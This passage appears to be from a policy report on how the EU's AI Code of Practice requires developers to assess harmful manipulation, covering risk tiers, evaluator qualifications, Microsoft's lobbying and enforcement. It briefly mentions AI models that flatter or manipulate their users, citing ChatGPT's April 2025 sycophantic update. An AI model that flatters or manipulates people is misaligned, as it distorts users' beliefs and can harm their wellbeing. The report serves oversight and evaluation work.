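It is unclear whether the definition covers a chatbot that flatters its own users. ChatGPT's users are a large population, and constant agreement can distort their beliefs. But "strategic" suggests that somebody has a plan, and "enabling" suggests that this person is using the model as a tool. However, the Code lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive as a possible source of risk, so the harm may not always require a person who uses the model to manipulate others. The Code's list of these tendencies includes hallucination and discriminatory bias but not sycophancy, though the list is not meant to be complete.

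### From a scenario to a release decision

For each risk on its list, a signatory gathers research, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. It then compares the results with limits it set in advance. For the four mandatory risks, the limits must be measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

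Suppose a company writes a scenario in which a political party uses thousands of fake accounts to chat with voters before a referendum. To test its model, the company recruits participants and measures how far the model moves their opinions on a 100-point scale. Professional canvassers move opinions by 4 points in the same test. The company sets its top tier at 8 points, twice the canvassers' effect. The Code also requires a safety margin, so the company treats any result above 7 as too high.

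If the model scores 6, the company can release it. If the model scores 7.5, the company must add safeguards and assess the risk again, or keep the model off the market. A psychologist's experiment could therefore hold up a release. But the company chose the limit, and if it had chosen 5 points, the model that scored 6 would have failed. (All these numbers are invented.)

The Code requires companies to use evaluation methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of relevant research. For manipulation, this arguably means experiments with human participants, like those run by Google DeepMind and the UK institute. A test in which one model tries to con another would be hard to defend as state of the art. The second draft tied the term to methods that most AI safety researchers would accept. The final wording makes it easier for psychologists and political scientists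 to argue that a test is out of date.

OpenAI's published framework for meeting its European obligations does not seem to satisfy these rules, because it does not define levels of manipulation or estimate the harm. The AI Office may have a fuller version, since companies only have to publish a summary.

If a change to a model's behavior seriously weakens the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the Code requires the company to repeat the whole assessment before releasing the change. An update that made a model much more persuasive could trigger this rule. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering probably would not have, unless OpenAI had already put sycophancy or emotional dependence on its list of risks.

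### Who must do the testing

Appendix 3 requires evaluation teams to "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge" so that they have a "multi-disciplinary understanding" of the risk. It does not name any disciplines. Evaluators can show that they are qualified in several ways:

- a doctorate, recognized peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
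- having developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

A political scientist who studies propaganda would qualify easily, but an engineer who built a popular persuasion benchmark might too. The Code calls these qualifications "indicative", so a company can also argue that someone with none of them is qualified. A team of engineers would need to explain where its knowledge of manipulation came from, but it could cite its own past testing for manipulation.

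The team must also have adequate access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Tests for manipulation need that version because the normal model might refuse to write propaganda that a determined campaign could still get out of it. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Four weeks is enough to run an experiment with one conversation per person, but too short to learn whether someone becomes dependent on the model over several months.

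The Code lists computing power, staff and engineering support among the resources that teams need. It does not mention money to pay participants or time for an ethics review, both of which a large experiment on people would require.

Companies must normally have independent outsiders evaluate the model as well. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. In the second case, they must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty.

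The EU Code of Practice requires outside evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk they assess, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and proper information security. A university psychology department might have the expertise in the risk but lack the other two. The rule favors organizations that already have all three, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

Outside testing had concentrated on other hazards. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes who tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. American and British government testers examined its cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, while Microsoft's red team covered "psychosocial harms" among other subjects. The longest continuous access was between two and three weeks, less than the four weeks the Code suggests. Microsoft is a major investor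 in OpenAI, so it might not count as independent under the Code.

### Microsoft's objections

Some of these staffing rules were unpopular with industry. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* calls for the drafters to remove "overly detailed credentials" for evaluation teams, such as the doctorate. The document names no author, but an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), lists Microsoft's German subsidiary as the sender. The subsidiary sent it to Germany's economy ministry on April 8, 2025.

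Microsoft argued that nobody had shown that such credentials make people better evaluators, and that requiring them could exclude people with other useful backgrounds. This is reasonable, since someone who has investigated romance scams for ten years may understand manipulation better than a recent graduate with a doctorate. Microsoft also noted that one team often designs an evaluation and another runs it.

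Microsoft's other requests would have reduced the demand for social scientists more. It wanted outside evaluation to be optional, because the AI Act allows internal testing and few outsiders were qualified. It also wanted to remove harmful manipulation from the mandatory list. It argued that manipulation is difficult to measure in a model alone because it depends heavily on the product built around the model, and that another part of the Act already bans manipulative AI systems.

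The first half of that argument resembles what Weidinger and colleagues say about context, but they concluded that evaluators should study people using the system, not, as Microsoft did, that model developers should not have to assess the risk. Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that developers can do at least some of this work, since the company measured a model's effect on participants in an ordinary chat.

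The final Code kept manipulation on the mandatory list, kept outside evaluation as the normal rule, and kept the doctorate as one of several possible qualifications. Microsoft still signed it.

### The dispute over democracy and discrimination

Members of the European Parliament had the opposite complaint about the third draft, published in March 2025. Meyer (2025) reports in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that the drafters had made it optional for companies to consider risks to democratic processes and to rights such as non-discrimination.

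Current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice president responsible for technology. They called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" and contrary to the Act, whose definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. They warned that a provider with extreme political positions could disrupt elections. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, suspected pressure from the United States.

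*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, made a similar objection. It said the draft also made it voluntary to assess risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

| Version | Manipulation and disinformation | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Companies must assess large-scale disinformation | Must assess |
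| Second draft | Must assess large-scale manipulation, such as election interference | Must assess |
| Third draft | Must assess harmful manipulation, but may ignore other risks to democracy | May ignore |
| Final Code | Must assess harmful manipulation and consider other risks to democracy | Must consider |

The third draft still required some tests related to elections, because harmful manipulation stayed on the mandatory list. Microsoft therefore asked for its removal. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which METR based mainly on the third draft, includes harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But a model can harm democracy or minorities without anyone using it to manipulate people. For example, the information it gives about voting might be worse in minority languages.

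The final text is a compromise. Companies must consider such risks when they make their list, but they can still decide a risk is not systemic and leave it out of the later steps. Discrimination did not return to the mandatory list. According to *AI Code of Practice*, a report by the news agency Agence Europe, Benifei and his colleague Michael McNamara welcomed the Code as a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would work in practice.

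### Enforcement and what outsiders can see

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. The Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

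Before releasing a model, a signatory normally gives the AI Office a report containing the model's evaluation results, a description of how the tests were run and scored, and at least five random examples from each relevant evaluation. In the report, the signatory must explain why it chose its outside evaluators and describe the access and resources its internal team had, but it does not have to list that team's disciplines.

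The public may see much less, because companies publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. The clearest published example of social science on manipulation appears to be the 610-person experiment in the Gemini 3 Pro report, which Google published under its own framework.

Incident reports may reveal hazards that a company missed. If a signatory has good reason to suspect that its model led to serious harm to someone's mental health, it must tell the AI Office within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone died. It must also consider these incidents the next time it identifies risks. A company could add emotional dependence to its list of risks this way, but only after some people had already been harmed.

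The AI Office needs people who can judge this evidence. When the Code came out, the experts who led work on the chapter recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and offering better pay and faster hiring to attract technical talent. In their statement, which does not mention social scientists, they also recommended a new unit to watch for developments at the frontier of AI, staffed by people with "a strong track record of technical work".
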